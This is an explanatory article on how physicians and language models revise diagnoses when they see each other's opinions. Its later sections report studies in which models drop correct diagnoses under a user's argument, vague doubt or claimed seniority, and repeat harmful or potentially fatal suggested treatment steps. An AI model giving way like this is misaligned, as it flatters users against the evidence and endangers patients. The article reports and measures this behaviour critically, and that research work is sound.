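In the later stage of the experiment, physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI prediction that always agreed with each other. For 177 physicians, the AI had already used the dipstick result, and a reminder of this appeared on every screen. These physicians should have revised their estimates by about 7 percentage points less on average than the other 195, whose AI had not used the result, but they revised them by only 0.2 points less.

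Physicians in both groups multiplied their estimated odds of infection by about 3 after two positive results. The correct figure was about 4 when the results were separate and about 2.4 when the AI had already used the dipstick. Correlation neglect therefore led the first group to under-react and the second to over-react.

Seeing a test result that the AI had already used also affected prescribing. Some physicians first saw a positive AI result alone for a patient with mild symptoms, and they prescribed antibiotics in 8% of those cases. When they later saw an equally accurate AI result together with a positive dipstick that the AI had already used, for a patient with the same symptoms, they prescribed in about 16%. The comparison was small, with 130 cases from 80 physicians, but the extra prescriptions followed a dipstick result that added almost no information.

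Fewer than 30% of the physicians believed they could see something in a dipstick that the AI misses, a claim that might be used to defend the response. Leaving these physicians out didn't change the pattern. Yet more than 75% considered it important to see the dipstick separately, and they went on to count its information twice.

Professional radiologists make a similar mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from AI predictions to two errors: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their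 own information.

Kovach and colleagues report that, in an early version of the paper, a model of belief revision that ignores overlap in this way fitted the radiologists' estimates better than 11 other models.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist read it with AI assistance. Their conclusion resembles the *JAMA* argument for autonomous AI, but it leaves some cases to radiologists because they may have information the AI doesn't.

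Practice with feedback may make physicians less likely to reject an AI's information. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, in which radiologists analysed lung scans for pulmonary embolism. As the radiologists received feedback over time, they rejected the AI's information less often, though they never stopped entirely. The Danish physicians, by contrast, encountered their AI tool only once and never learned whether it had been right.

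### Advice of unknown reliability

The Danish physicians knew the tool's stated accuracy. People often get advice without being told how accurate the source is, as in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues. The 377 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They weren't clinicians, and the task wasn't medical.

Each participant viewed 160 photographs, estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21, and could revise each estimate after seeing the AI's verdict. About half the participants learned that the AI was right 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group. The others learned nothing about its accuracy.

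When the AI disagreed with them, confident participants revised their estimates by more than Bayes' rule justifies, while nearly undecided participants revised by less. Those who had put the probability at 10% or lower moved from an average of 2.5% to an average of 32%. Given the AI's actual error rates, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, and an estimate of 10% to 24%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points after the same advice, compared with about 24 under Bayes' rule.

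These calculations assume that the AI's answer was independent of the participant's own look at the photograph. It wasn't entirely, so the correct changes would probably be somewhat smaller. The calculations also take participants' confidence at face value, which is generous given that only 62% of their first answers were right. An overconfident person may do well to revise more than the rule prescribes. Even so, it is odd that participants were harder to persuade when they were undecided than when they were nearly certain.

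The participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, still well short of the AI's 76%. Even after revising, 91% were less accurate than the AI. The informed group revised in much the same way as the others. They had read that the AI's accuracy was 76%, but when asked afterwards, they estimated it at 68% on average.

Whether physicians show this pattern is uncertain. The model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists implies that they revise mid-range estimates by more percentage points than extreme ones, the opposite of what Kovach and colleagues found. Radiologists may differ from the public, or people may respond differently to a bare "over 21" than to a numerical prediction.

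### Following wrong advice

Participants in these experiments lost accuracy mostly by giving good advice too little weight. Researchers have to supply bad advice to find automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice when their own information should have led them to reject it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions given to one group, while the other group got suggestions without errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on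 a composite measure of diagnostic reasoning.

The course clearly didn't make physicians immune. It may still have helped them, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

It is less clear how much harm the errors did, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Suppose, with invented figures, that physicians would score 75 alone, 85 with correct suggestions and 70 with flawed ones. The two groups would then differ by 15 points, but the flawed suggestions would have lowered scores by only 5. The other 10 points would be the benefit of correct suggestions, which physicians given flawed ones missed. Adding a third group that worked without ChatGPT would allow researchers to measure the harm and the missed benefit separately.

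A colleague's confident mistake might have done just as much damage. If so, the problem is too much trust in plausible advice from any source, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it. The trial didn't test this, because nobody in it got wrong advice from a person. Researchers could test it with the Danish method by giving two groups the same wrong paragraph, attributed to ChatGPT for one group and to a consultant for the other.

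The answer would matter for policy, but it wouldn't make the harm to patients any smaller.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. That leaves fewer occasions for automation bias, but it could also make physicians less watchful. In 2026, a team including Sheikh and Alizai studied the problem with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians in a six-case trial to test whether a nudge could lead physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

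### Influence without adoption

Physicians seem much harder to sway about treatment in intensive care, where there is often no right answer, than they were about diagnosis in these trials, where there was one. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive care fellows to think aloud while they planned treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. (Fellows are physicians who have finished their residency and are starting to make decisions on their own.) The team chose complicated cases from real hospital records. The fellows had to decide about fluids, diuretics (which remove fluid) and vasopressors (which raise blood pressure).

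Each fellow saw AI information for three of the four patients. Depending on the screen, this was a risk of death, a list of unusual features, a summary of what clinicians had done for 100 similar patients, or an explicit recommendation.

When fellows agreed with the AI, it was usually because they had already reached the same view. Some adopted its plan when they didn't yet have one. It was much rarer for them to adopt AI information that went against their initial assessment, and they did so only after something surprising on the screen had led them to see the patient differently. Sivaraman and colleagues give no count, so "much rarer" is a judgement from transcripts rather than a rate. Outright rejection was extremely common.

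The AI still seems to have influenced the fellows just by mentioning a treatment, whatever it implied about the treatment's merits. For one patient, a man in his seventies, every version of the AI screen mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six who saw no AI information, only one considered them.

Another patient had a history of heart valve disease, which the AI listed as unusual and which could have been a reason to give her less fluid. Four of the five fellows who saw the list searched the record for more evidence, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI information gave her more than a litre. Anyone who counted only how often physicians followed the AI would record those four as having disregarded it, although it had prompted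 them to look for the evidence that decided the question.

The numbers are very small, and fellows don't always know what influenced them. Many agreed with the AI afterward but denied that it had affected their decision, and they may or may not have been right.

Some of the rejections were probably sensible. For two of the patients, the AI's figures favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, and many fellows disagreed. The figures were based on the outcomes of similar patients, and clinicians give vasopressors to the sickest ones. Patients who got the drugs may therefore have done worse because they were sicker, not because the drugs harmed them. One fellow rejected the AI's suggestion after reasoning that the patient might have kidney failure caused by liver disease, which would call for a higher blood pressure. The fellow kept the original plan but now had a better reason for it.

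### How under-use and over-use coexist

Timing may explain the mixed findings. The Danish physicians had to commit to a figure before they saw the AI's result, and a third of them then barely changed it. The intensive care fellows adopted the AI's plan most readily when they had none of their own. A physician who opens a chatbot while still puzzling over a case has no estimate to defend, and so has little reason to resist a fluent wrong answer. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them varied only the timing.

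The advice also differed in form. The Danish tool gave a single word, positive or negative, while ChatGPT could offer a readable argument. Even a bad explanation may persuade a physician who distrusts an unexplained result.

The same physician can revise too little in one case and too much in another. Suppose the emergency physician always treats the system's ratio of 4 as if it were 2, and never thinks about overlap. Starting from 11%, this physician moves to 20%. That is too little if the records and the examination are independent, but happens to be correct if half of the system's evidence comes from an old clot that the physician has already taken into account. If the physician has already read the records and reached 33%, the same habits raise the estimate to 50%, when it should not change at all. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied had much the same habits, so an observer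 could find them too stubborn or too trusting depending on the case.

Results also depend on which cases researchers choose. In the earlier model of 100 patients, a physician who always adopts the system's answer gains 18 correct diagnoses and loses 8. If a trial used only the ten patients the system gets wrong, this physician's accuracy would fall from 80% to zero, and the researchers would report serious over-use. If it used only the other 90, a physician who always ignores the system would miss 18 diagnoses that the system gets right, and they would report under-use. Both findings would be accurate, but a hospital could not use either one to judge how its physicians do on the mix of right and wrong advice they actually receive.

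### When keeping one's view is not a mistake

Private evidence can't explain why physicians in the Danish experiment were reluctant to revise their views, because both groups read the same descriptions and no physician had examined the patients. When physicians respond differently to equally accurate results depending on the label, something other than the evidence is influencing them. In a fifth of the AI cases, the physician didn't revise at all, which amounts to treating the result as worthless.

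A low rate of changed decisions in a real clinic is much harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues cite work by Ashesh Rambachan to point out that professionals who depart from an algorithm's recommendation aren't necessarily making an error if they have information the algorithm lacks. Such contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, even though the AI's predictions didn't. Physicians may also correctly revise their credence without changing the treatment, if the old and new figures fall on the same side of the threshold.

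We learn little about how well physicians revise by counting their changed diagnoses, even when every question has a right answer. In the model of 100 patients, the physician alone diagnoses 80 correctly and disagrees with the system on 26. Three such physicians could each switch to the system's answer for six of those 26 patients and get different results. One who switches only when the system is right ends with 86 correct diagnoses, one who picks the six at random ends with about 82 on average, and one who switches only when the system is wrong ends with 74.

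To tell good judgement from stubbornness, a hospital would need to know the patients' outcomes and what information each physician had that the system lacked. It could compare cases in which the physician has examined the patient with cases in which the physician and the system have only the same scan. Physicians who rely on private evidence should keep their own view more often when they have examined the patient. If they keep it just as often when they have only the scan, private evidence is a poor explanation for their confidence.

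## How do AI systems revise in practice?

Researchers can give a language model the same case in as many fresh conversations as they like, add a physician's opinion to some of them, and compare the answers. They can't test a physician this way, with and without the AI's opinion, because the physician will remember the patient from the first encounter.

Lopez and colleagues did this with 61 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They used eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of these have settings for *reasoning*, the text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and the different settings made 21 variants. Every variant worked through each case 20 times under each of these conditions:

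- **Alone:** the model had only the description of the patient.
- **Expert input:** it also had an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's suggested next steps.
- **Misleading input:** it had the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced physician might plausibly suggest.

The instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

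One patient, for example, had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The expert listed it along with viral infections and leukaemia, and suggested measuring B12. The misleading version left out pernicious anaemia but kept the other diagnoses. Its suggestions were high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

### How the physician's list changes the model's

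Expert input raised the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 variants improved. Misleading input lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 variants. Given these averages, sharing a physician's list with the model makes it more likely to list the right diagnosis overall, unless physicians miss the diagnosis almost four times out of five.

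But the gain is less useful than it looks. The right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model that copied the list without reading the case would have included it every time. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better reasoning from this kind of copying. A physician who has already thought of pernicious anaemia also benefits little from seeing it on the model's list. The loss is more serious, because it occurs when the physician has missed the diagnosis and most needs a second opinion.

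GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most. It listed the right diagnosis in 57% of runs when working alone, but in only 27% after reading a physician's list that omitted that diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, and with more reasoning it lost between 1.7 and 4.4 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting stayed at about 79%.

The order of the model's list tests reasoning slightly better than its contents do, because a model that copies six diagnoses from an expert still has to rank them. Expert input made all 21 variants more likely to rank the right diagnosis first, but some of that improvement may also come from copying. If the expert's list includes pernicious anaemia, a model that would never have listed it unaided can copy the six diagnoses in random order and still put it first one time in six.

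Lopez and colleagues call this influence *content steering*, meaning the clinician's content that appears in the model's output beyond what the model would have produced alone. They measure it by comparing the overlap between the two lists with and without the clinician's input, since a model and an expert often produce the same diagnoses independently. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after expert input. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

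A physician can recognise sycophancy when a model drops its own answer and agrees with theirs. Content steering is harder to notice, so the physician may mistake their own idea, repeated by the model, for a second opinion.

Some of the drop after misleading input could be reasonable. If a competent physician has considered a case and left out a diagnosis, that is weak evidence against it, and the model had no way to detect that this physician was unreliable. But the model's instructions were to analyze the case independently.

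Real physicians' mistakes can reduce a model's accuracy much more than the average suggests. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the lists that clinicians had written for six other cases in an earlier trial. In five of the cases, which GPT-4o had diagnosed almost perfectly without help, at least some of the clinicians had missed the diagnosis. Their lists made no difference in three of the five. In another, the share of runs with the right diagnosis fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in the last it fell from 90% to 2% (4 of 180 runs).

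The average loss of 5.4 points may also be too low for new patients, because some models may have seen the published cases and their answers during training. Lopez and colleagues say this would make a model more likely to keep the right diagnosis, and some of their data fit that explanation. For all 12 Claude and Gemini variants, misleading input did more harm on cases published after the model's training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored 75% alone and 76% after misleading input on older cases, but dropped from 66% to 58.5% on newer ones. GPT-5 showed no clear pattern. Each group had only 20 to 41 cases, so chance may explain part of the difference between older and newer cases.

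### How often models repeat harmful suggestions

Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do to the patient, which left 246 steps with some potential for harm. A repetition counted only if the model endorsed the step as part of its own plan, so mentioning it in order to reject it did not count. These are the averages across the 21 variants:

| Worst likely harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
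|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the risk in a single conversation, because a step that appears once in 20 runs counts as much as one that appears every time. The second column leaves out steps that appear in, for example, a third of the runs. A physician who asks once faces a risk somewhere between the two.

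The models copied the expert selectively. On average, they repeated 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps in more than half of the runs, a far higher share than for any category of harmful steps. Part of that difference arises because models often suggest sensible tests on their own.

GPT-4o was much less selective. It repeated 95.8% of the helpful steps in more than half of the runs, but also 29.6% of the potentially fatal ones. The Gemini models adopted the fewest harmful suggestions, but also the fewest helpful ones, between 51% and 55%. The figures for potentially fatal steps are the least certain, since the percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps.

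### What happens when the physician argues

In the next experiment, a simulated clinician openly disagreed with the model. Lopez and colleagues took runs in which the model's list included the right diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis from the list. The clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly, giving five reasons drawn from the case each time.

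In the anaemia case, the clinician argued for cold agglutinin disease, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and claimed that one of the patient's blood tests was "diagnostic" of it. The clinician was reinterpreting findings that the model already had, and so had no private evidence.

*Corrigibility* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected. *Susceptibility* is the share of initially right answers that it gave up, and *resilience* is the share that it kept.

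| Model | Corrigibility | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers in response to almost any argument. GPT-5 kept 93.8% of its right answers with reasoning and 54.3% without it. With reasoning, it also kept about three quarters of its wrong answers, even when the clinician named the right diagnosis and gave five reasons for it. Lopez and colleagues call models like GPT-4o and Llama conformist, and models like GPT-5 with reasoning dogmatic.

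Neither extreme reliably leads to the right diagnosis. In the earlier model of 100 patients, the physician and the system disagree about 26, and the system is right in 18 of those cases. Suppose that the physician argues every time and that the system responds at the rates in the table. The middle column below shows how many of the 26 patients the system ends up diagnosing correctly. The last column shows the same count with the roles reversed, so that the physician is right in 18 cases.

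| System | System right at first in 18 of 26 | Physician right in 18 of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 19.0 | 12.2 |

GPT-4o ends up about as accurate as the physician arguing with it. GPT-5 with reasoning does best against the weaker physician, but it gets only one more patient right than a system that never revises its answers, and it misses much of the benefit of the stronger physician's input. A good reviser would do well with both physicians, which requires responding to the quality of the argument.

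The models responded somewhat to the quality of the suggested diagnosis. In 20 of the 21 variants, they adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the case contradicted or one that only an inexperienced physician would propose. Even so, GPT-4o gave up 78.5% of its right answers for the inexperienced physician's suggestions.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* gives its top mark for resisting sycophancy to a model that explains its disagreement without giving in or becoming unhelpfully rigid. That is the right target, but the second-highest mark goes to a model that politely defends its position with evidence. If every user in the test is mistaken, a model that never changes its answer can therefore score well.

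### Does more reasoning make a model stubborn?

GPT-5 was harder to persuade with reasoning than without it, but Lopez and colleagues used a different version of the model for each condition. Across the reasoning settings, corrigibility stayed between 26.3% and 27.5%, and susceptibility between 5.6% and 7.3%. Almost all of the change therefore came with the switch between versions, which may differ in ways other than reasoning, such as how OpenAI trained them.

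Results for other models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 gave up 33.9% of its right answers without extended reasoning and about 43% with the larger reasoning budgets, so reasoning made it easier to mislead. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an older set of models, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, held on to right answers much better than DeepSeek-V3.2. A hospital can't assume that more reasoning will make a model resist bad arguments or ignore good ones.

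### What a change of answer tells the physician

Suppose a physician argues for embolism and the system drops its own diagnosis and agrees. How much more confident should the physician become? By Bayes' rule, that depends on how much more often the system gives way when the physician is right than when the physician is wrong:

$$\text{likelihood ratio of a change} = \frac{\text{corrigibility}}{\text{susceptibility}}$$

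Lopez and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, but their figures give about 1.0 for GPT-4o, 1.9 for GPT-5 without reasoning and 4.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. If the model agrees, a physician who was 50% confident before the argument should therefore become 51%, 65% or 81% confident, respectively. GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that the physician is right, because the model would have agreed anyway.

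A model's agreement isn't informative just because the model rarely changes its answer. Qwen3 with reasoning changed its answer even less often than GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.8 because it rejected good arguments nearly as often as bad ones.

A model's refusal to change its answer is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of wrong answers the model keeps divided by the share of right answers it keeps. For GPT-5 without reasoning, this is 13.6% divided by 54.3%, or 0.25, so a physician who put the probability that the model is wrong at 50% should lower it to 20%. With reasoning, the ratio is 0.79, and the physician should lower the probability only to 44%. A refusal is therefore more informative from the version without reasoning, which changes its answers more readily. A change of answer is more informative from the version with reasoning.

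These ratios are rough. Corrigibility was measured on cases the model first got wrong, which were probably harder, and susceptibility on cases it got right. The arguments also differed, since one set supported true diagnoses and the other false ones. In every conversation either the model or the clinician was right, while on a ward both may be wrong. The model had also already seen an expert's list that included the right diagnosis, which may have made the clinician's later argument for it more persuasive. To get a usable ratio, a hospital would have to record how its own system responds to its own physicians over an ordinary mix of patients.

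### Reasons, rank and bare assertion

Lopez and colleagues also compared arguments for the plausible wrong diagnosis with and without the five reasons. These are the shares of right answers that each model gave up:

| Model | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 45.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.9% | 44.2% |
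| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 73.9% |

Explicit reasons made GPT-5 and Qwen3 easier to mislead but made the two Claude models harder to mislead. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine an argument more critically when it includes explicit reasons, and may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement. They add that their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

The clinician always gave reasons when arguing for the right diagnosis, so it is unknown how often these models would accept a correct suggestion without reasons. This matters to a physician deciding how much explanation to give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be more discerning when it gets reasons, or it may be less willing to change its diagnosis.

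An AI system can be swayed more by a user's claim of authority than by a medical argument. Xiao and colleagues asked nine models medical questions, then pressed them over three messages to abandon their correct answers. GPT-4o and two other models had already answered all the questions correctly, so lack of knowledge was an unlikely cause of failure. When the user only asked GPT-4o to check its answer, it abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers by the third message. The figure was 58.1% when the user claimed that a wrong answer was safer, 63.1% when the user gave a plausible but false medical argument, and 96.2% when the user posed as the hospital's chief of medicine.

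The written questions included all the facts, so seniority should have mattered little. Xiao and colleagues also found that a model's initial accuracy poorly predicted its stability under pressure. GPT-4o was initially among the most accurate of the nine models, but it kept only about 42% of its correct answers across the four kinds of pressure.

### When the patient disagrees

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old by the standards of late 2026. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) covers nine models, including two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users of the two most popular chatbots get. The other seven are openly available.

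In this study, the disagreement comes from a patient, played by another language model. Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote 1,391 cases in the first person. The model under test read each case and ranked five possible diagnoses. The patient then sent three messages that added no symptoms or test results. In most conversations, the patient insisted on a particular belief, such as a plausible wrong diagnosis, an unrelated disease or an invented one like "Avernex syndrome". In others, the patient only voiced doubt, or accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions.

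Averaged over the nine models, the patient's wrong belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was plausible. The newer models did better, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna with plausible beliefs. But they often dropped their leading diagnosis for something else. The following table gives the share of conversations in which it had changed by the end:

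| What the patient did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Asked practical questions | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Insisted on an invented disease | 15.3% | 24.0% |
| Insisted on a plausible wrong diagnosis | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Voiced doubt without naming a disease | 48.4% | 63.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in a fifth of the conversations where nobody objected, so some of the changes that followed objections are probably random variation too. Even allowing for that, vague doubt led to more changes than a specific wrong claim did. Perhaps a model can check a named alternative against the case and reject it, but treats "something about that doesn't feel right" as a request for a different answer.

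A physician who types only "I don't think this is a clot" might have a similar effect, although nobody in this study posed as a physician. The system might then drop embolism and rank pneumonia first without any evidence for pneumonia.

Further insistence added fairly little. For every model but one, at least 70% of the changes came after the patient's first objection.

Manoranjan and colleagues count any move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy, because the patient added no clinical information. This is a little too strict. Their most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease, and the nine models adopted this belief in 43.0% of conversations on average. But this patient also described a long illness and many doctors who had offered only common diagnoses, which, if true, is some evidence for a rare disease. It isn't evidence for an invented disease, yet Gemma 3, one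 of the openly available models, adopted invented diseases in half of the relevant conversations.

When the patient named the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.7% of conversations based on exam-style cases. It started out wrong in about 40% of them, so it corrected roughly one in six of its wrong answers. When the patient named a plausible wrong diagnosis, it abandoned about one in five of its right answers. Most models adopted correct beliefs more often than incorrect ones, but for Gemma 3 the difference between correct and plausible wrong beliefs was only 1.4 percentage points, so its agreement would be almost no evidence that the patient was right.

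How easily a model gives way also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted only 10.7% of patients' plausible beliefs here, compared with 78% of the suggested answers in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but a hospital should be wary of judging a model by a sycophancy score from a different kind of conversation.

### What the tests can't measure yet

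In the embolism case, the system should move from 50% to 33% when given the examination findings. None of these experiments tests whether a model would move that far, because they record only which diagnosis or answer it chooses. A drop from 51% to 49% may therefore count as a changed answer, while a drop from 90% to 55% counts as no change.

Manoranjan and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, but the ratings were of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both rated their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 in more than 99% of conversations. When the patient voiced vague doubt, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 42.0% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 61.6%. For six of the openly available models, the team also calculated the probability of each leading diagnosis from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The average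 rating was 4.6 for the diagnoses with the lowest probabilities and 4.9 for those with the highest.

How a model will revise is also hard to predict from its size or medical training. Medical training seemed to help in one comparison. MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about plausible wrong beliefs, while Gemma 3, which shares its base model, did so in 79.2%. But Xiao and colleagues found that another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, was only modestly more stable than a general one and still gave way most of the time. The larger of two Llama models gave way less in the patient study, but in Xiao and colleagues' tests a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was more stable than one with 30 billion.

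As of early October 2026, we had found no comparable test of models released after Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, though one may exist. Manoranjan and colleagues also ran both models with reasoning turned off, so their results may not apply when reasoning is turned on.

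## Which working arrangements make revision on both sides safer?

A hospital can decide who answers first, what each side sees, and what happens when they disagree, even though it has little control over how its physicians think or how a company trained its language model. A good arrangement keeps the physician's and the AI's first estimates independent, then lets each side revise for good reasons. These aims can conflict, because measures that keep an estimate independent may also keep its errors from being corrected.

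### Committing before looking

Combining the physician's 11% and the system's 50% into 33% is valid only because neither influenced the other. Suppose the physician sees the 50% before examining the patient, judges a borderline calf to be swollen, and reports 25%. The same formula then gives 57%. The patient and the records haven't changed, but the system's opinion now counts twice, once directly and once through its influence on the physician's examination.

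Committing to a figure first prevents this and makes the revision visible. A physician who writes down only the final 33% may have weighed the records properly, or may have started at 33% and ignored the system.

However, people may defend what they have written down. The Danish physicians had to give a figure before they saw the AI's result, and a third of them then barely changed it. A probability may be easier to revise than a diagnosis, since going from 11% to 33% doesn't involve admitting a mistake. I don't know of an experiment that compares the two.

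Asking the physician to answer first keeps only the physician's estimate independent. If the software then sends that answer to a language model along with the case, the model's estimate is not independent of the physician's.

### A trial of who goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of consultation. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the team had customised only with written instructions.

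In one group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI system and read its diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the system could produce a table listing the diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and the evidence for and against it. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the next steps.

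| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of at least about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

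I wouldn't conclude from this that the AI should go first. The AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points on these cases, so physicians who relied on it more would have scored higher regardless of how well they reasoned. On cases that the AI often got wrong, relying on it more would have lowered their scores. The trial also had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so their 7-point gain includes any improvement they would have made by reviewing the case again on their own.

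Physicians who had committed to an answer still revised it. Fourteen of the 43 typed nothing to the system beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its analysis. Across the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. About 96% of all the physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, so some were probably more confident in answers that had got worse.

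The AI lost more of its independence. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's and the AI's lists in 29 cases from each group. In the AI-second group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. The 3% is hard to interpret because those physicians wrote their lists after seeing the AI's.

Lopez and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison using physicians' answers from the same trial. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the physician in 8.3% of runs when it had only the case, and in 79.4% when it also had the physician's answers, despite instructions to do its own analysis.

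Telling a model to ignore an opinion is evidently a poor substitute for withholding it. The obvious solution is for the software to run the model on the case alone, store the result, and reveal it only after the physician has answered. Neither group in the trial worked this way, so we don't know how well it would work. It would also rely less on users following instructions. Six physicians didn't follow them on every case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, and all six were in the AI-second group.

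The system sometimes changed its view for good reasons. In one case it claimed that a patient had a fever, and a physician pointed out that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual cutoff. The system correctly withdrew the claim, but a model that agrees with everyone would also have done so if the physician had denied that a patient at 103°F had a fever.

The trial has other limits, most of which Everett and colleagues acknowledge. The written cases supplied every finding in advance, the participants had volunteered for a study of AI, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In 10% of the AI-second cases, the system failed to produce the table comparing the two views. An earlier trial used the same cases with an uncustomised model and found no significant benefit, which Everett and colleagues take as evidence for their design. But 32% of the participants in that trial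 had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so greater experience may explain part of the improvement.

### Warning the model about the physician

Withholding the physician's opinion isn't always possible, because it may appear throughout the notes that the model has to read. Lopez and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of warning on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the physician's input. The other changed the model's standing instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors. They also tested both warnings together.

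The warnings worked well for the list of diagnoses. A misleading physician had lowered the share of runs in which GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis by about 10 percentage points, and each of the three strategies closed that gap. None of them reduced the benefit of an expert's input, which is encouraging because a warning that made models ignore everyone would also have made them ignore good advice.

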